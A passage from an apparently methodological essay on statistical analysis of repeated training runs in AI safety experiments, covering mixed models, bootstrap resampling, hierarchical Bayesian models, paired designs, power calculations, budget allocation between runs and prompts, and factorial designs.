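The left-hand side is the log-odds, which, unlike a probability, can take any value. The fixed effects, *α* and *β*, are the control arm's baseline and the effect of the method. The other terms are random effects, modelled as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero. *b*<sub>r</sub> is one run's chance deviation from the average, *c*<sub>p</sub> is how readily any model complies with a given prompt, and *d*<sub>p</sub> is how much the method's effect on that prompt differs from its average effect. The software estimates the variance of each random effect.

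Leaving out *b*<sub>r</sub> reintroduces pseudo-replication. Leaving out *d*<sub>p</sub> means assuming that the method shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt, which makes the interval too narrow for a claim about new prompts. If the researcher collects several responses from each run to each prompt, she also needs a random effect for every combination of run and prompt, because those responses resemble one another.

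Published examples often omit a random effect for the training run. The tidyverse guide to vitals, an R package for evaluating language models, fits a statistical model to 225 graded answers from three language models. It includes a random effect for the question but none for the run, which is right for comparing three finished models. The guide warns that ignoring the question effect makes real differences between models harder to detect, because all the models answer the same questions. In a study of training methods, each run belongs to only one arm, so ignoring the run effect makes chance differences look real. A researcher who copies the guide's formula into such a study will therefore omit the more important correction.

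For the invented experiment, a linear version of the model gives the effect directly in percentage points. With the standard deviations assumed above, the standard error of the effect is 2.6 points. The next table shows how the standard error depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to.

| What the claim covers | Standard error of the 6-point reduction |
|---|---|
| These eight models on these 500 prompts | At most 0.9 |
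| These eight models on new prompts of the same kind | 1.6 |
| New runs of the two recipes on these 500 prompts | 2.2 |
| New runs on new prompts | 2.6 |

The *t* test on run averages gives the third figure. This figure reflects all the variation between runs but none of the variation in the method's effect across prompts, because all the runs answer the same prompts. The gap between 2.2 and 2.6 is small because there are 500 prompts, and it would be much larger with 50.

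One problem with fitting a mixed model to few runs is choosing the distribution for the interval. The normal distribution gives 0.9 to 11.1 points. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard way to choose the degrees of freedom, gives about 11 of them and an interval of 0.3 to 11.7. Keeping the six degrees of freedom from the *t* test is more cautious and gives −0.4 to 12.4. Whether the interval excludes zero therefore depends on a choice that many papers don't report.

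Software can also underestimate the run variance. Maximum likelihood, a common method, divides the runs' squared deviations by eight instead of six in this example, so it has the same bias as the uncorrected cluster-robust formula. Restricted maximum likelihood fixes this for linear models. Sometimes the software estimates the run variance as exactly zero, and the model then treats the runs as interchangeable. An estimate of zero from two runs per arm is no evidence that the runs are alike, because an experiment like this one would produce it about 16% of the time even though the true standard deviation between runs is 2.9 points.

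### Resampling runs and prompts

For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their initial weights and data order. They developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which does not assume normal distributions, to analyse such collections of models.

In the invented experiment, the researcher would draw four runs at random, with replacement, from her four control runs, so one run may appear twice and another not at all. She would do the same for the treated runs, then draw 500 prompts with replacement and use the same prompts for both arms. She would calculate the difference between the arms from the resampled table and repeat the whole process thousands of times. The spread of these differences estimates the standard error, and the share with the wrong sign serves as a one-sided p-value.

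A study of gender bias by Sellam and colleagues shows why both kinds of resampling matter. They compared two ways to weaken BERT's association between occupations and gendered pronouns, both using text with the pronouns swapped. One continued training the 25 existing models on this text, and the other pretrained 25 new models on it from scratch. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's behaviour and real employment statistics. The correlation averaged 0.256 with continued training and 0.192 with pretraining from scratch.

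| What the bootstrap resamples | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the runs would have reported strong evidence that pretraining on the altered text works better. The evidence is weak when the occupations are resampled too. Having only 60 occupations limited the precision of the comparison more than the number of runs did.

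The proof that the Multi-Bootstrap works assumes large numbers of both runs and test items, and four runs per arm are too few. Resampling only the runs in the invented experiment gives a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 2.2, the same shortfall as before. In one resample out of 64, all four control runs are copies of the same run. Resampling prompts as well raises the standard error to about 2.7 points, close to the mixed model's 2.6. That agreement is partly luck, because the double resampling counts the noise specific to each combination of run and prompt more than once, which happens to offset the missing run variance.

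When each base model has several fine-tuning runs, Sellam and colleagues advise resampling the base models and averaging over all the fine-tuning runs of each model drawn. This keeps runs from the same base model together.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The statistical models in its examples have levels for repeated answers, questions, subdomains, domains and language models. Researchers can add a level for training runs, which the examples don't include.

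Such a model estimates every level at once through partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, more strongly when the group's own data are noisier. In the invented experiment, noise makes up 18% of the variance of the run scores if the standard deviations are as assumed above. The estimate for the control run that scored 35% therefore moves 18% of the way to the arm's mean, to about 34.2%.

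Luettgau and colleagues argue that researchers should not average their data before analysing them, because averaging hides variation at the lower levels and leads to overconfidence. The argument is strongest when groups differ in size. In one of their examples, a model answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model gives an estimate midway between the two accuracies. When every run answers the same prompts, as in the invented experiment, averaging over prompts leaves out only the uncertainty about new prompts and does not make the researcher overconfident about new runs.

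They also claim that the approach gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points. Some of that stability comes from the prior, which has a large influence when there are few runs. In one example, their prior for the standard deviation between language models is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. A researcher who used it for training runs with compliance rates near 27% would be assuming a 95% chance that the true standard deviation is below about 4 percentage points. That is reasonable for the invented experiment, but it would be badly wrong for the "Remote" filter in Sahu and Pandey's study, where the scores clustered near 0.09 and 0.80. The standard deviation there is about 1.8 in log-odds, 18 times the prior's scale. A researcher with few runs should therefore say where her prior came from, ideally earlier repeats of a similar recipe, and show how the result changes under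 a wider prior.

Luettgau and colleagues compare two models by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. They conclude that the models differ if the intervals are separate and that they are equivalent if one interval lies wholly inside the other, and they treat partial overlap as inconclusive. This rule can miss a difference. In the invented experiment, the *t* intervals for the two arms (26.6% to 34.4% and 20.6% to 28.4%) overlap, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. The rule can also wrongly suggest equivalence, because a wide interval can contain a narrow one only because the arm with the wide interval has too little data. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself and, for a claim of equivalence, check whether it falls inside a range that the researcher chose in advance as negligible, as Nadaf did.

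### When to pair runs

If each treated run has a natural match in the control arm, the researcher can analyse the differences within pairs. Pairing can help a lot or do harm. Suppose the run numbers in the invented experiment are seeds, and she compares the arms seed by seed. The reductions are 7, −1, 14 and 4 points. Their average is still 6, but its standard error is 3.1 points and the p-value rises to 0.15.

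Suppose instead that the partners are runs trained on the same draw of data, and that the same eight rates are paired differently: 27% with 21%, 29% with 24%, 31% with 25%, and 35% with 28%. The reductions are 6, 5, 6 and 7 points, with a standard error of 0.4 points and a p-value of 0.0007. The researcher has to choose the pairs before she sees the results, because sorting the rates afterwards would produce a pattern like this from almost any data.

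If the two runs in a pair have a correlation of *r* and each arm has run variance *σ*², the average of *n* paired differences has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)/*n*. A positive correlation therefore makes the comparison more precise. But pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. With four runs per arm they fall from six to three, so the correlation has to be above roughly 0.4 before pairing gives a narrower interval. A permutation test on pairs swaps the labels only within each pair, so four pairs allow 16 arrangements and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.125. The test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

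Runs that start from the same base model are often worth pairing. The 25 original models in Sellam and colleagues' study had bias scores between 0.1 and 0.7, and after extra training on the altered text they scored between 0.0 and 0.4. The ranges overlap, but most of the models scored lower than they had before the extra training. In a paired analysis, the average reduction was 0.162 (p = 0.001). Pairing runs that share a dataset can help in the same way when the data draw causes much of the variation, as it did for the hardest of Sahu and Pandey's corrections. But if the datasets that suit one method don't also suit the other, the correlation between the arms will be low and pairing will help little.

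A shared seed number is a much weaker reason to pair runs, because the same shuffle puts different examples in each position if the arms train on different data. Even with the same data, repeating the pretraining seed barely made refusals more alike in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The researcher should treat runs that share only a seed number as unpaired unless earlier experiments show a clear correlation between them. Sellam and colleagues do this when the two arms cannot start from the same checkpoints, assuming a correlation of zero. This makes the interval too wide if the true correlation is positive.

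### Runs that either succeed or fail

The mean across runs may not be close to the result of any single run. Suppose the treated models in the invented experiment had complied with 5%, 6%, 42% and 45% of the prompts. Two runs would have nearly eliminated compliance, while the other two would have produced models that complied more often than every control model. The mean would still be 24.5%, and the method would still appear to reduce compliance by 6 points. The *t* test would give a p-value of 0.6, which a hurried reader could mistake for evidence that the method has little effect.

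When outcomes fall into two groups, a paper should plot each run separately and report the share of runs that failed and the average score in each group. The researcher should define failure before looking at the results, for example as a compliance rate above 20%, so that she can't choose the cut-off that makes the method look best. The failure rate also needs a confidence interval based on the number of runs. If two of five runs fail, the exact 95% interval is 5% to 85%, and if four of ten fail, it is 12% to 74%.

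A model of such data needs a distribution with two peaks. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern across tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where agents tended to either pass every attempt at a given task or fail every attempt. A beta-binomial model, in which each success rate comes from a beta distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1, fitted their data better than the usual binomial model. The same model could describe training runs that succeed or fail completely. A mixture of two distributions would suit outcomes like those on the "Remote" filter better, but five or ten runs are too few to estimate its shape with any confidence.

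The permutation test stays valid whatever the shape of the distribution, and the researcher can also compare failure rates directly. Suppose a method is meant to prevent runs from collapsing, and two of four control runs collapse but none of the four treated runs do. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements of the two collapses among the eight runs, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.43.

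## How many training runs are needed, and what can be learned from only one?

The number of runs an experiment needs depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the standard deviation between runs. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and the usual target is 80%.

### Seven runs per arm for a five-point effect

With *n* runs per arm and a standard deviation of *σ* between runs, the difference between the two arms' averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). A test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect *Δ* has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

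*n* = 2 × (2.80*σ*/*Δ*)².

If *σ* is 3 points and *Δ* is 5, the formula gives just under six runs per arm. The formula assumes that *σ* is known, but a *t* test uses an estimate from the runs, which requires about one more run per arm. The experiment therefore needs seven runs per arm, or 14 models.

Adding prompts can't lower that figure, because *σ* describes how much the runs' true scores differ. Using too few prompts raises the number of runs needed. If the harmful-response rate is about 30% and each run answers its own 500 prompts, measurement noise raises the number to ten per arm. With 50 prompts, it is about 33. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) saw this limit in speech recognition when they measured how unequally a model's errors fall on speakers with different accents. Enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the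 confidence interval for one trained model nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between training seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

The required number of runs rises with the square of *σ*/*Δ*, so halving the effect roughly quadruples it:

| True difference between arms | Runs per arm if *σ* is 3 points | Runs per arm if *σ* is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 7 |
| 5 points | 7 | 24 |
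| 3 points | 17 | 64 |
| 2 points | 37 | 143 |
| 1 point | 143 | 567 |

Published calculations give similarly large numbers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, estimates that detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that 90% power would require about 11 runs per arm for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect. For the website-operating agent, Sahu and Pandey found that five runs or fewer can show that training beats no training, but about 46 per condition are needed to distinguish two corrections whose success rates differ by 18 points.

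An experiment with too few runs usually misses a real effect and exaggerates the effects it does detect. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of detecting a true 5-point difference is only about one in three. If the sample standard deviation is also 3 points, the observed difference must reach 6.8 points to be significant, so a significant result will usually overstate the true effect by at least a third.

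Showing that a method makes no difference requires a separate calculation of how many runs are needed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs each. The average scores differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the aim was to show that the true difference was below 0.01. Knopov and Shvai estimate that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of showing this, even if the methods were identical, and that an 80% chance would require 12 runs per method. By their formula, a safety researcher would need about 40 runs per arm to show that her method changes usefulness by less than 2 points, if the standard deviation is 3 points.

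Claims about rare failures also require many training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that if none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%. The same arithmetic applies to failures, so a researcher needs 29 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten fails, and 59 to show that fewer than one in twenty does.

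### Estimating the standard deviation from three runs

A researcher planning an experiment rarely knows *σ*. If she estimates it as *s* from *n* runs with normally distributed scores, (*n* − 1)*s*²/*σ*² follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for *σ* therefore runs from

*s*√((*n* − 1)/*χ*²<sub>0.975</sub>) to *s*√((*n* − 1)/*χ*²<sub>0.025</sub>),

where the subscripts mark the points below which 97.5% and 2.5% of the distribution lie. For three runs those points are 7.38 and 0.0506, so an estimate of 3 points has an interval from 1.6 to 18.9. The next table shows how the interval shrinks with more runs, and how many runs per arm a 5-point effect would require at each end of it.

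| Runs used to estimate *σ* | 95% interval if *s* is 3 points | Runs per arm for a 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 18.9 | 3 to 225 |
| 5 | 1.8 to 8.6 | 4 to 48 |
| 10 | 2.1 to 5.5 | 4 to 20 |
| 20 | 2.3 to 4.4 | 5 to 14 |

A standard deviation estimated from three runs also falls below the true value 63% of the time, because the chi-square distribution is skewed. A researcher who enters this estimate into the power formula will therefore usually plan too small an experiment.

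Knopov and Shvai tested the use of small pilots to choose the number of runs, using a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per method, used it to calculate how many runs the main experiment needed, and then drew fresh runs for that experiment. The main experiments were meant to have an 80% chance of showing that two identical methods were equivalent, but they succeeded only 66% of the time, because two thirds of the pilots had led to too few runs. A minority of the models were unusually poor, and a pilot of ten runs in total has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%.

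They address this by planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance instead of the estimate. Using the 80% bound raised the success rate to 80% and the average total number of runs, including the pilot, from 34 to 50. In the running example, if a pilot of five runs per arm gives a standard deviation of 3 points, the upper bound is 4.0 points, so the researcher would plan 11 runs per arm instead of seven.

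Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten seeds for paired comparisons. The relevant standard deviation there is that of the differences within pairs. Knopov and Shvai recommend excluding the pilot runs from the final test in the simplest version of the design, because reusing them makes the number of runs depend on the data being tested.

### How to divide a budget between runs and prompts

Suppose each run costs *c*<sub>R</sub> to train and each prompt costs *c*<sub>P</sub> to answer and judge. An arm with *n* runs and *m* prompts per run then costs *C* = *n*(*c*<sub>R</sub> + *mc*<sub>P</sub>), and its average score has variance (*σ*<sub>R</sub>² + *σ*<sub>W</sub>²/*m*)/*n*, where *σ*<sub>R</sub>² and *σ*<sub>W</sub>² are again the variances between and within runs. Replacing *n* with *C*/(*c*<sub>R</sub> + *mc*<sub>P</sub>) gives

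(*σ*<sub>R</sub>² + *σ*<sub>W</sub>²/*m*)(*c*<sub>R</sub> + *mc*<sub>P</sub>)/*C*.

More prompts per run reduce the first bracket but increase the second, because they leave less money for runs. Setting the derivative with respect to *m* to zero gives *σ*<sub>R</sub>²*c*<sub>P</sub> = *σ*<sub>W</sub>²*c*<sub>R</sub>/*m*², so the best number of prompts per run is

*m* = √((*c*<sub>R</sub>/*c*<sub>P</sub>) × (*σ*<sub>W</sub>²/*σ*<sub>R</sub>²)).

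The best number of prompts per run does not depend on the total budget, so a researcher with more money should keep that number the same and train more models.

If a run costs $50 and a prompt 1 cent, the cost ratio is 5,000. With a harmful-response rate of 30% and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the variance ratio is 0.21/0.0009, or about 233. The square root of the product of these two ratios is about 1,080, so the researcher should use roughly 1,100 prompts per run. Eight runs per arm would give her an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, at a total cost of about $970. With one run per arm, the same sum would pay for over 43,000 prompts per model, but the standard error of the difference would be 4.3 points instead of 1.7.

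The exact number of prompts per run matters little. With 500 or 2,000, the same budget gives a variance less than 10% above the minimum. With 5,000 the variance is 42% above the minimum, and with 100 it is more than twice the minimum.

The calculation assumes that every run gets new prompts. If all the runs share the same prompts, prompt difficulty cancels out when the arms are compared, and the best number of prompts per run is lower. A researcher who wants to generalise to new prompts should still treat the number the formula gives as a minimum.

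*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) derives the same square-root rule for dividing a budget between new prompts and repeated answers to each prompt. If new prompts cost nothing, one answer per prompt is best. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the rule to programming tests and finds that repeated answers start to improve precision for the money once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 answers. It adds that some variances can't be estimated without repeated answers. Likewise, when training runs are very expensive, using the recommended number of prompts may leave enough money for only one run per arm, which gives no estimate of *σ*<sub>R</sub>.

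### Repeating only the control

Suppose a researcher can afford only one run with her method, but can repeat the control. She can estimate *σ* from the control runs and ask whether the treated run lies outside their range. With *k* control runs, the difference between the treated run and the control average has a standard error of *s*√(1 + 1/*k*), and the *t* distribution has *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. If *s* is 3 points, the smallest significant differences are:

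| Control runs | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47 points |
| 3 | 15 points |
| 5 | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points |
| Unlimited | 5.9 points |

Even with unlimited control runs, the true effect would have to be 8.4 points for an 80% chance of detection, because the result of the single treated run still varies by chance.

This design is most useful when many comparisons share one control. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the 7.7-point range of one configuration to judge every effect in their project. They advise running this control before testing variations of a recipe.

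The design assumes that the treated recipe varies as much as the control. Han's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because two arms with the same base model and prompts had ranges that differed by a factor of 20. A safety method that works in some runs and fails in others would vary more than its control, and the test would produce too many false positives. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that they measured their range on one configuration of one model family, and that applying it to others is an assumption.

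Repeating only the end of the control run takes less compute than repeating all of it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single pretraining runs because they are expensive, but it also takes a checkpoint from 90% of the way through the control run and finishes training from it three times, on separate data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Scores on some individual tests varied more, with a range of 1.3 points on one set of science questions. All three versions share the first 90% of training, so the differences between them don't include variation from initialisation or early data. The variance between full runs is probably larger, but these runs don't show by how much.

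*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run instead of the variation between seeds, on the grounds that measuring seed variation in large models takes too much compute. This is a reasonable measure of how much a score fluctuates near the end of training, but it can't show whether the whole run scored unusually well by chance.

### Borrowing the variance from smaller models

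A researcher can also estimate *σ* by repeatedly training a small model, then assume that a large one varies by the same amount. With one large run per arm and a known *σ*, the difference between arms must exceed 1.96 × √2 × *σ*, or about 2.77*σ*, to be significant. Ginjala and colleagues publish thresholds calculated this way for readers who compare two single-run systems. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the threshold is 8.3 points, and a true effect of about 12 points has an 80% chance of exceeding it.

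The evidence is mixed on whether the variance between training runs of small models carries over to larger ones. *The FID Lottery* found that the seed-to-seed standard deviation in image generators stayed between about 0.7% and 2.1% of the average score at every model size and stage of training, and that larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. In language models, *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) repeated each pretraining setup with 20 seeds and counted how often training broke down. Training never broke down on clean data at any model size. With random noise mixed into the data, it broke down more often in larger models, so repeated runs of a small model would understate the risk for a large one.

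Training settings can affect the variance between runs as much as model size does. *Straight to Zero* (2025) repeats training only for its model with 111 million weights. The five runs gave nearly the same loss at most settings, but differed considerably at the highest constant learning rate (the size of each weight update), where training sometimes became unstable. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a model with 50 million weights five times and reports that seed variation was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. A standard deviation three times as large requires nine times as many runs for the same precision. These settings usually change between a small model and a large one, so a variance measured on the small model may not apply to the large one.

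Ginjala and colleagues found that doubling and diversifying their training data reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a particular difference from five to one. (A formula based on the normal curve can return one, though no test is possible with one run per arm.) They conclude that the variance has to be estimated for each situation rather than taken from another.

The borrowed variance figure must at least come from the same behaviour. Knopov and Shvai calculated that the accuracy of 25 BERT models had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on one language task and 6.1 on another. Most studies of large and small models measure the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, and refusal rates may behave differently. If small models never show a behaviour, its variance among them is zero, and that figure can't be used to estimate the variance in a model large enough to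 show it. König and colleagues add that experiments on small models alone cannot establish that a result holds at a larger scale.

If the researcher assumes a standard deviation of 3 points and the true value is 6, a method that does nothing will appear to have a significant effect 33% of the time. She should report the largest standard deviation at which her result would still be significant, so that readers can judge whether the true value is likely to be below it.

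### Many experiments inside one run

Another option is to randomise pieces of training data instead of whole runs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2026) carried out ten experiments during a single pretraining run on 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion weights. They reproduced earlier findings on contamination (test questions that leak into the training data), poisoning (planted data that change a model's behaviour) and memorisation. The experiments had little influence on the model's overall performance.

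In privacy tests described by König and colleagues, researchers decide at random which of many planted examples to include in training. The unit is therefore the piece of data rather than the run, as in the earlier example with 200 harmful topics. The researchers can calculate exactly how often someone would guess correctly by chance which examples were included, without training a second model. The result is an average over the planted examples, and it usually can't show the effect of any one of them.

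The main threat is again interference between units. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose using continued pretraining to check for interactions between experiments, and found negligible interactions in their setup. This result is encouraging for narrow experiments, such as whether a model has learned a particular fact, but less so for safety training. Suppose the model in the 200-topic example refuses 60% of harmful requests before training, and afterwards refuses 90% on the 100 treated topics and 80% on the 100 untreated ones. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 10 points, although the method raised refusals on the treated topics by 30 points.

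A researcher could reduce this problem by assigning broader groups, such as all requests about fraud or all those about weapons, because the effects of training are less likely to spread between them. But she would then have fewer units, and the result would still describe only one run. A different run might generalise more or less from the same examples, and adding topics within one run would not show how much runs differ.

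### Factorial designs

Factorial designs don't help with a single run, but they let a researcher use the same set of runs to answer several questions. She switches several changes on and off in combination, instead of testing each against its own control. Suppose she wants to test four changes to a recipe. Running each of the 16 combinations once puts each change in eight runs and leaves it out of the other eight, so every comparison uses all 16 models. If the effects add up, that is enough for 80% power to detect a 5-point effect with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing each change separately with seven runs per group would take 35 runs, even with a shared control.

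Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model this way. The changes can be combined in 32 ways. Sengupta trained the 16 combinations that include an odd number of changes, each with two seeds, for 32 runs in total. The average effect of each change is therefore estimated by comparing 16 runs with it to 16 without. Testing each change separately against a shared control would have taken 96 runs to reach the same precision.

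Leaving out half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. In this design, the measured effect of one change also includes any interaction among the other four, and the measured interaction of two changes also includes any interaction among the other three. Running more seeds of the same combinations does not separate these effects, so the researcher has to either assume that interactions among three or more changes are small or train some of the missing combinations.

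The repeats were still valuable. With only the first seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the measured effects, using a method that assumes most effects are close to zero. This gave a standard deviation between runs of 0.020, in units of loss, whereas the repeated runs gave 0.0036. The first estimate was too high because most of the changes had real effects, which the method counted as noise. Only three of the five changes stood out using the first estimate, but a fourth and several interactions also stood out using the second.

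Factorial designs also measure a slightly different effect, averaged over combinations of changes. One of the five changes lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it to the unmodified model, but had almost no effect when averaged over the other combinations. The average is useful to a developer who plans to use a safety method alongside other changes, but could mislead one who plans to use it alone and needs its effect on the unmodified model.

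### Limiting the claim to the model in hand

If none of these designs is possible, a researcher can still limit her conclusion to the finished model, or claim only that a result can occur. Neither conclusion requires an estimate of run-to-run variance.

A paper can also make different claims at different scales. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the training run as the unit and lists the number of runs for each experiment, so readers can see which results come from repeated training runs. Most of its smaller models have three to five seeds, larger ones have one to three, and some experiments consist of a single run. A safety paper could similarly use small models to estimate a method's average effect and how much that effect varies between runs, then present a single large run as a check that the effect can also appear at that scale.

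### Is replication worth the cost?

The main objection to replication is that it uses money and computing time that could go to new ideas. With 16 fine-tuning runs, a laboratory could compare 15 methods with a control once each, or test one method properly, with repeated runs of it and the control. Single runs are often the better use of the budget when deciding what to try next. If two methods differ by 5 points on average and runs have a standard deviation of 3, the better method will score higher 88% of the time when each is trained once, so a developer who has to choose one loses little by trusting that result.

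The argument is weaker when the difference is small or when the researcher wants to publish a claim about the method. At a true difference of 1 point, the better method scores higher in only 59% of single-run comparisons. The power calculation also weakens the objection, because it shows that large effects don't need many runs. With two runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, a researcher has about a 90% chance of detecting a 20-point effect. A 2-point effect needs 37 runs per arm, and a researcher who can't afford that many can't establish the effect, whether she does one run or several.

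Relying on single runs can also waste money. When accuracy didn't improve, Kirouane and Petrocheilos built five more datasets to try to raise it, before their repeat runs showed how much the score varied by chance alone. They couldn't afford the 11 to 40 runs per arm needed to detect their effects, and they present that as a finding.

The objection that repeated runs cost too much is much stronger for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Van der Weijden and colleagues needed half an hour per fine-tuning run on consumer graphics cards. At that rate, the 14 runs that are enough to detect a 5-point effect in the example above would take about seven hours.
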